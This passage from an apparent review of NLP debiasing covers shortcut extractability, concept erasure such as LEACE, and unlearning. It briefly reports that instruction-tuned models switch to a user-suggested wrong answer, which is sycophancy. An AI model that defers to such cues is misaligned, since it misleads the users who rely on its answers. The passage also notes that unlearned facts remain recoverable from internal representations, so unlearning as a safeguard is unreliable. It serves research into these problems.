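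They fine-tuned RoBERTa to predict people's occupations from short biographies. For each occupation, they measured the difference between the shares of women and men whom the model classified correctly. They then correlated this gap with the percentage of women in the occupation. A correlation near zero means the gap does not tend to rise or fall with that percentage.

Orgad and colleagues used three debiasing methods for this task, all of which change the training data. Oversampling repeats examples, and subsampling discards them, until each occupation has equal numbers of women and men. Scrubbing deletes first names and words such as "she" and "husband". After fine-tuning, the researchers froze RoBERTa and retrained the classification layer on the original, biased data. They averaged the results over ten random seeds.

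| Debiasing | Compression of gender | Gap correlation before retraining | Gap correlation after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.12 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Oversampling | 8.52 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Subsampling | 3.57 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Scrubbing | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Subsampling reduced the correlation by 0.44 before retraining, but by only 0.08 afterwards. Most of its benefit was therefore in the classification layer, and Orgad and colleagues call such debiasing "cosmetic". They also trained only a classification layer on subsampled data, with RoBERTa frozen from the start. The correlation was 0.15, which confirmed that this layer can greatly reduce it by itself.

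They recommend compression as a warning sign of superficial debiasing. Across all their occupation models, compression explained about 5% of the variance in the gap correlation before retraining and 30% after it. Compression is at best a rough guide to the gap correlation. Scrubbing left gender much less extractable than subsampling did, but the two models had almost the same correlation after retraining.

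On a second task, coreference resolution (finding which expressions refer to the same person or thing), one of Orgad and colleagues' methods changed the representation more deeply. It added copies of training examples with male entities replaced by female ones. Compression fell from 1.98 to 1.50, and the gap in performance between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences fell from 6.63 to 2.30 points. After retraining, the gap was still only 3.67 points, compared with 6.07 without debiasing.

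Orgad and colleagues say their results differ from those of Mendelson and Belinkov, because some of the debiasing methods they tested lowered extractability while others raised it. They leave the reason to future work. Oversampling doubled extractability without using a bias-only model, so correcting for such a model cannot be the only way to raise it.

Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, retrained the last layer on balanced rather than biased data. One task, Waterbirds, used images in which most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land. They measured accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. They debiased with group DRO, which minimizes the loss on whichever group the model currently handles worst.

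Worst-group accuracy was 68.8% with ordinary training and 90.6% with group DRO. Retraining the last layer on data with equal numbers from each group brought the ordinary model to 91.1% and the group DRO model to 90%. The ordinary model's representation already contained the information needed to recognize the birds, and group DRO had mainly improved how the last layer weighted that information.

Waterbirds is a fairly easy test of this, because an image model that had never trained on it reached 88.2% when Izmailov and colleagues fitted only a new last layer. But they found the same pattern on their other tasks, including MNLI, where the model was BERT and the shortcut was negative words. After they retrained the last layer, no debiasing method kept an advantage of more than one or two points over ordinary training on any task. They did not test product of experts, focal loss or confidence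 regularization.

### Extractability and later fine-tuning

A shortcut that the current classification layer ignores could still affect predictions if someone fine-tunes the model again. In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) tested whether how easily a feature can be extracted before fine-tuning predicts whether the model will use it afterwards. They paired a target feature, which always determines the label, with a spurious feature that usually accompanies it. They varied how many training examples contained the spurious feature alone, since only these show that it is unreliable.

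To compare extractability, they divided the number of bits needed to send the spurious feature's labels by the number needed for the target's. A higher ratio means the target is relatively easier to extract. They let the whole model train while measuring this, whereas Mendelson and Belinkov fitted a linear probe to frozen vectors.

In Lovering and colleagues' first experiment, a small network classified sequences of ten numbers, and the spurious feature was the presence of a 2. When the target was the presence of a 1, which is about equally easy to detect, the network made no errors once 0.1% of the training examples contained a 2 but no 1. When the target was that the first and last numbers match, the network kept relying on the 2 even when a large share of the examples contained a 2 without the match. Lovering and colleagues found the same relationship in language models, including BERT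 and RoBERTa, on 20 datasets about whether sentences are grammatical. In a summary of the work, they note that they have not established that the relationship is causal.

The pattern also appears in reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (Cruz, Pona and colleagues, 2023) trained GPT-2 to continue film reviews. GPT-2 was rewarded for positive text when the prompt had the target feature, such as a rating above 6 out of 10, and for negative text when it did not. The harder the target feature was to extract, the more counterexamples GPT-2 needed before it stopped relying on the spurious feature. Three tasks of increasing difficulty required 1%, 5% and 50% counterexamples. The researchers excluded failed training runs and tested only one pair of features at a time.

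However, extractability alone does not make a model prefer a feature. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) describes tests in which RoBERTa models were fine-tuned on data that fitted a linguistic rule and a surface cue equally well, so they could use either. The models learned to represent the linguistic features early in pretraining, but needed far more pretraining data before they preferred them.

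Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, give a theory of when a model will switch from one feature to another. They treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels. The total cost of a solution is the number of bits needed to describe the solution itself, L, plus the extra bits per example that its imperfect predictions cost, D, multiplied by the number of examples, N. A robust solution therefore becomes cheaper than a shortcut when

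N > (L_robust − L_shortcut) / (D_shortcut − D_robust)

If the robust solution takes 1,000 more bits to describe but saves 0.1 bits per example, the switch happens at 10,000 examples. Marty and colleagues tested the theory on images of handwritten digits, with colour as a simple shortcut, and found that neural networks switched between features in the predicted order.

By this reasoning, a debiasing method that makes a shortcut easier to extract would lower L_shortcut, so the model would need more data in its next round of fine-tuning before it favoured the robust solution. This is only a prediction, because none of these experiments began with a debiased model.

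## Fixing outputs and fixing representations

The debiasing objectives that Mendelson and Belinkov tested target a model's outputs, so researchers judge them by its predictions. When a method targets the model's internal representations instead, researchers measure how much information about the bias a probe can still recover from them.

### Debiasing contrastive learning

In *Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding*, Yougang Lyu and colleagues set out to solve the problem found in 2021. Their method, debiasing contrastive learning (DCT), adds a second loss that acts on the representation. Contrastive learning trains a model to give similar vectors to some pairs of examples (positives) and dissimilar vectors to others (negatives). DCT uses a bias-only model, TinyBERT, to help choose both kinds of pairs.

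- **Positives** have the same label as the training example but differ from it in their shortcuts. Lyu and colleagues first collect the examples on which TinyBERT gives a wrong label a probability of at least 0.6, since the shortcut probably points the wrong way there. From these they take the 150 that lie farthest from the training example.
- **Negatives** have a different label but similar shortcuts. For each training example, the method finds the differently labelled example with the closest vector in TinyBERT. It repeats the search at every epoch, and adds other negatives from a queue of stored vectors.

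For an entailed pair with high overlap, a positive might be an entailed pair with little overlap, and a negative might be a high-overlap pair without entailment. If r is the example's vector, r₊ a positive's and r₋ a negative's, the loss for one positive is

−log [ exp(r · r₊ / τ) / Σ exp(r · r₋ / τ) ]

The sum runs over the negatives, and τ is a constant set to 0.04. In training, this loss has a weight of 0.1 and the ordinary loss has a weight of 0.9.

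Lyu and colleagues then reran the 2021 probing tasks. The table gives their results for models trained on MNLI. Reweighting is the same as debiased focal loss with γ = 1.

| Training | Overlap compression | Overlap probe accuracy | HANS accuracy | MNLI accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 3.29 | 88.8% | 61.2% | 84.2% |
| Reweighting | 3.68 | 90.4% | 66.2% | 82.6% |
| Product of experts | 3.68 | 92.4% | 67.3% | 81.6% |
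| Confidence regularization | 4.34 | 93.3% | 64.9% | 84.2% |
| DCT | 2.79 | 85.4% | 68.3% | 84.2% |

A second team reproduced the 2021 finding. The three older methods raised compression on all seven probing tasks, although some increases were tiny (2.44 to 2.47 for NegWords on MNLI with product of experts). Confidence regularization had the highest compression on every task but improved performance the least on HANS and FEVER-Symmetric, which counts against the stronger claim that bias becomes easier to extract as robustness increases.

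DCT lowered compression on every task and still had the best HANS score. It beat product of experts by only one point, about the size of the standard deviations, so the two may be equally robust. Even so, a model can improve on HANS while its shortcuts become harder to extract.

DCT did not remove the shortcut, however. Its compression of 2.79 is still well above the 1.9 that Mendelson and Belinkov measured in BERT before fine-tuning. It is also unclear whether lower extractability caused the better HANS score. Ordinary contrastive learning, which does not use the bias-only model to choose examples, reached 63.2% accuracy on HANS, but Lyu and colleagues did not report its compression.

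### Shortcuts that the test does not cover

A challenge set can show that a model no longer relies on one shortcut without showing what it relies on instead. In *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023) added two shortcuts to each of six small datasets and debiased BERT against only one of the two.

In their lexical inference task, the model had to recognize synonyms and antonyms. For example, "What the group hate most is the sickness" entails the same sentence with "illness" in place of "sickness". The targeted shortcut was a single word, with "like" instead of "hate" marking entailment and "love" marking non-entailment. The hidden shortcut was a prefix, "What we think" or "What we believe", which matched across the two sentences only when the label was entailment. The researchers measured how often the model's answer agreed with the label associated with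 each shortcut, where 0.5 means the shortcut had no influence.

| Training | Targeted shortcut | Hidden shortcut | Accuracy with neither shortcut present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.902 | 0.750 | 67.6% |
| Reweighting | 0.486 | 0.999 | 67.1% |
| Product of experts | 0.495 | 1.000 | 70.1% |
| Confidence regularization | 0.418 | 0.825 | 66.6% |

Product of experts eliminated the model's reliance on the targeted word, but the model then followed the prefix every time. Its accuracy without either shortcut rose by only 2.5 points. The debiasing would have looked successful on a challenge set for "like" and "love", and a probe for those words would not have revealed the switch to the prefix either. Confidence regularization's value of 0.418 suggests overcorrection, since the model answered against the targeted shortcut more often than with it.

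Reweighting and product of experts increased reliance on the hidden shortcut in all six tasks. Confidence regularization increased it in three and reduced it in the other three, although Ravichander, Stacey and Rei describe the increase as consistent.

They also tested datasets with only the targeted shortcut. On a task that required common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to, debiasing removed most or all of the reliance on the shortcut, but accuracy stayed between 50% and 53%. The model had no easier feature to switch to and did not learn the task. Planted shortcuts are cleaner than natural ones, so these experiments show that switching can happen but don't measure how common it is in datasets such as MNLI.

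One response is to search more widely for shortcuts. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) had a language model propose surface features as short programs, and kept those that were statistically associated with a label. A second language model then edited each feature out of real examples while preserving their meaning. The classifier was using a feature if its prediction shifted after the edit. On MNLI, BERT used nine of the ten features they tested and RoBERTa used six.

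Ravuru and Srivastava then debiased the models with training groups balanced on the confirmed features, which raised HANS accuracy by up to 12.58 points. On sentiment data, the classifier used none of the proposed features and debiasing against them did not help, so a correlation in the dataset is not enough reason to debias a model.

### Erasing a property from the vectors

Fixes to representations can also succeed on one measure and fail on another. In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) examined two methods for removing gender bias from word embeddings, which give each word a fixed vector. One well-known method finds the direction that separates male from female words and removes it from words that should be neutral. The methods substantially reduced bias by their own definitions, but Gonen and Goldberg could still recover it from the distances between supposedly neutral words.

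Linear concept erasure has a stronger goal, which is to prevent any linear classifier from recovering the property. *Null It Out* (2020) introduced INLP, the method of repeated projections used in amnesic probing. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that one well-chosen projection hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and changed the similarities between other words less.

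*LEACE* (2023) replaces the repeated training with a formula. The simplest version applies when the property z is already known for each vector x. For a property that is either present (z = 1) or absent (z = 0), the formula reduces to

x′ = x − (z − p)(μ₁ − μ₀)

Here p is the share of examples with the property, and μ₁ and μ₀ are the average vectors of examples with and without it. The formula moves both averages to the same point. The standard version does this without requiring z for new examples, and it changes the vectors as little as possible on average.

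Equal averages guarantee that no linear classifier can have a lower expected loss than a constant guess. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes three limits of this guarantee. First, it is exact only for the data used to fit the formula. Second, it does not cover nonlinear classifiers. For example, if vectors with the property lie at −1 and 1 and the others at 0, the averages can be equal, but a nonlinear classifier can detect the property from the distance to zero. Third, a linear classifier may still detect the property among examples with the same task label.

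The last limit is especially important for shortcuts, which by definition predict the label. Suppose that 80% of high-overlap pairs are entailed, compared with 30% of other pairs. Suppose also that a linear classifier's entailment score is one point higher for entailed pairs than for non-entailed ones in both groups. If the score depended only on the label, it would average 0.8 for high-overlap pairs and 0.3 for the others. Erasing overlap makes these averages equal, which requires scores such as these:

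| | Not entailed | Entailed | Group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low overlap | 0 | 1 | 0.3 |
| High overlap | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The classifier now penalizes overlap by half a point among pairs with the same label. In general, the penalty is βd, where β is the difference between the two entailment rates and d is the gap in score between the labels. He and colleagues prove that whenever β is not zero, a linear score on the erased vectors cannot both distinguish the labels and be free of the property within each label. The overlap example is an illustration that does not come from their paper, but it shows that erasure can cause the same kind of overcorrection as product of experts.

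He and colleagues tested this on images. In one dataset of chest X-rays, 88% of the images with a chest tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of the others. After LEACE, they could still detect the tube among images with the same diagnosis. Their alternative equalizes the averages within each diagnosis. It recovered most of the diagnostic performance that linear classifiers had lost with LEACE, and the tube was about as detectable within each diagnosis as it was after LEACE.

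Erasure does more direct harm when the task requires the property, as Joshi and colleagues argue that NLI requires negation and word overlap.

### Whether erasure changes later predictions

Removing bias from a pretrained model may have little effect once someone fine-tunes it. Tokpo, Delobelle and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can It Go?*, tested three ways of reducing gender bias in BERT-large and ALBERT-large, a related model:

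- further pretraining on text with the gendered words swapped
- retraining the model so that vectors for stereotyped words are perpendicular to those for gendered words
- removing a gender direction from the sentence vectors.

They then fine-tuned the models to predict occupations from biographies and to detect toxic comments. None of the three methods significantly reduced the gap between the shares of women and men that the models classified correctly. Deleting or swapping gendered words in the fine-tuning data worked better, and swapping them in both pretraining and fine-tuning worked best.

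Removing the gender direction alters the sentence vector that the classifier receives, whereas the other methods change the model before fine-tuning. With the direction removed, predictions changed less when the researchers swapped the gendered words in a test example. But in ALBERT, a linear classifier could still match stereotyped words to their associated gender almost as accurately as before the removal.

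Other evidence is more favourable to changing representations. *The Birth of Bias* (2022) found that changing the gender bias in the input embeddings of an LSTM, an older type of language model, also changed the model's bias in later tasks. Tokpo and colleagues also describe a 2019 study by Prost and colleagues in which standard debiasing of word embeddings could make an occupation classifier less fair, while a stronger version gave the fairest results with little loss of accuracy. The effect therefore depends on how thoroughly a method removes the information and whether the model can relearn it from the later task.

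### Evidence from large language models

Output tests can also miss bias in current language models. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025) reports that models that appeared fair in simple hiring tests showed race and gender biases of up to 12% when the prompts included realistic details, such as a company's culture.

Research on unlearning compares outputs with representations more directly. Unlearning is training meant to make a model forget particular information. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, begin with a mathematical reason why the two can differ. A language model's last layer turns a vector r into one score per possible word, Wr + b, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If a direction v adds the same amount to every score, the softmax cancels it:

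softmax(W(r + av) + b) = softmax(Wr + b)

Information stored along v therefore has no effect on the output, even if a probe can easily detect it. Similarly, a classifier's linear layer that turns BERT's 768 numbers into scores for three labels has at least 766 independent directions like v.

To test whether this happens in practice, Reisizadeh and colleagues trained probes that generate text from a model's internal vectors. They trained each probe on some of the questions the model was supposed to have forgotten and tested it on others. One question asked when Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. Models unlearned with three different methods answered 2004, 2001 and 2000, but probes on an earlier layer produced the correct year, 2005.

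Because the hidden information remained, models trained with the existing methods could be fine-tuned for 75 steps on a small part of the forgotten material and recover much of the rest. Reisizadeh and colleagues therefore proposed PARS, a representation-level method that trains a model so that probes at several layers fail to recover the answers. After the same fine-tuning on a set of news articles, verbatim recall was 61% lower and recall of facts was 19% lower than with SAM, an earlier method designed to resist relearning. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) applies a similar idea to toxic text by removing the internal features that distinguish toxic continuations from harmless ones.

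Unlearning is the closest parallel to the 2021 study, because a model's outputs improve while a probe can still recover what the training was meant to suppress. But unlearning targets facts rather than shortcuts, and these experiments do not show that it made the facts easier to extract.

Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, found that outputs and representations changed together. They compared pretrained models from five families with versions trained to follow instructions, using prompts with misleading cues such as "I think the answer is (C)". In four families, the pretrained model switched from a right answer to the suggested wrong one less than 5% as often as the instruction-trained version. These are counts rather than rates, so part of the difference could come from pretrained models having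 fewer right answers to switch from. In the models' representations, the signal that separated switched answers from unchanged ones was three to five times stronger after instruction training.

Gupta and colleagues also tested whether the models used this signal. Subtracting its direction from the internal vectors corrected 7–20% of the switched answers, compared with under 5% for a random direction. But instruction training is not meant to remove a particular bias, so this result does not show what debiasing does.

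In another case, a model behaved worse when its internal representation of an attribute was weaker. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Blind*, compared Llama 3 70B before and after alignment, the training meant to make a model helpful and harmless. Explicit prompts asked whether the model agreed with a stereotype, such as a link between "black" and "revolver". Implicit prompts asked it to match the words "black" and "white" with words such as "revolver" and "wallet". Alignment reduced biased answers to explicit prompts from 49.6% to 8.1%, but increased them on implicit prompts from 64.1% to 91.4%. Random matching on the implicit prompts would give 50%.

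Sun and colleagues looked for the cause in the smaller Llama 3 8B. They copied the internal vectors for "black" and "white" from the implicit prompts into a new prompt that asked whether a word referred to race or colour. The aligned model's vectors favoured colour, while the unaligned model's favoured neither strongly. The researchers suggest that the aligned model's safeguards against stereotypes work only when it represents the words as being about race.

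Two interventions support this explanation. Replacing the vectors with ones from the phrase "Race: black and white" reduced implicit bias in the aligned 8B model from 97.3% to 71.2%. Fine-tuning the model on 431 examples that treated the two words as racial terms reduced it to 42.4%. Fine-tuning only the early layers also reduced explicit bias, from 61.1% to 11.5%. Fine-tuning all the layers, however, increased the share of prompts that the model failed to answer clearly from 0.7% to 16.8%.

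Like the 2021 study, this one compares outputs and representations before and after training. However, it examines a social attribute, race, and alignment training, which is much broader than debiasing against one shortcut. Its internal test also measures which meaning of an ambiguous word the model represents, not how easily a probe can extract race. Still, its interventions show that strengthening a sensitive attribute in the representation can reduce bias in the output.
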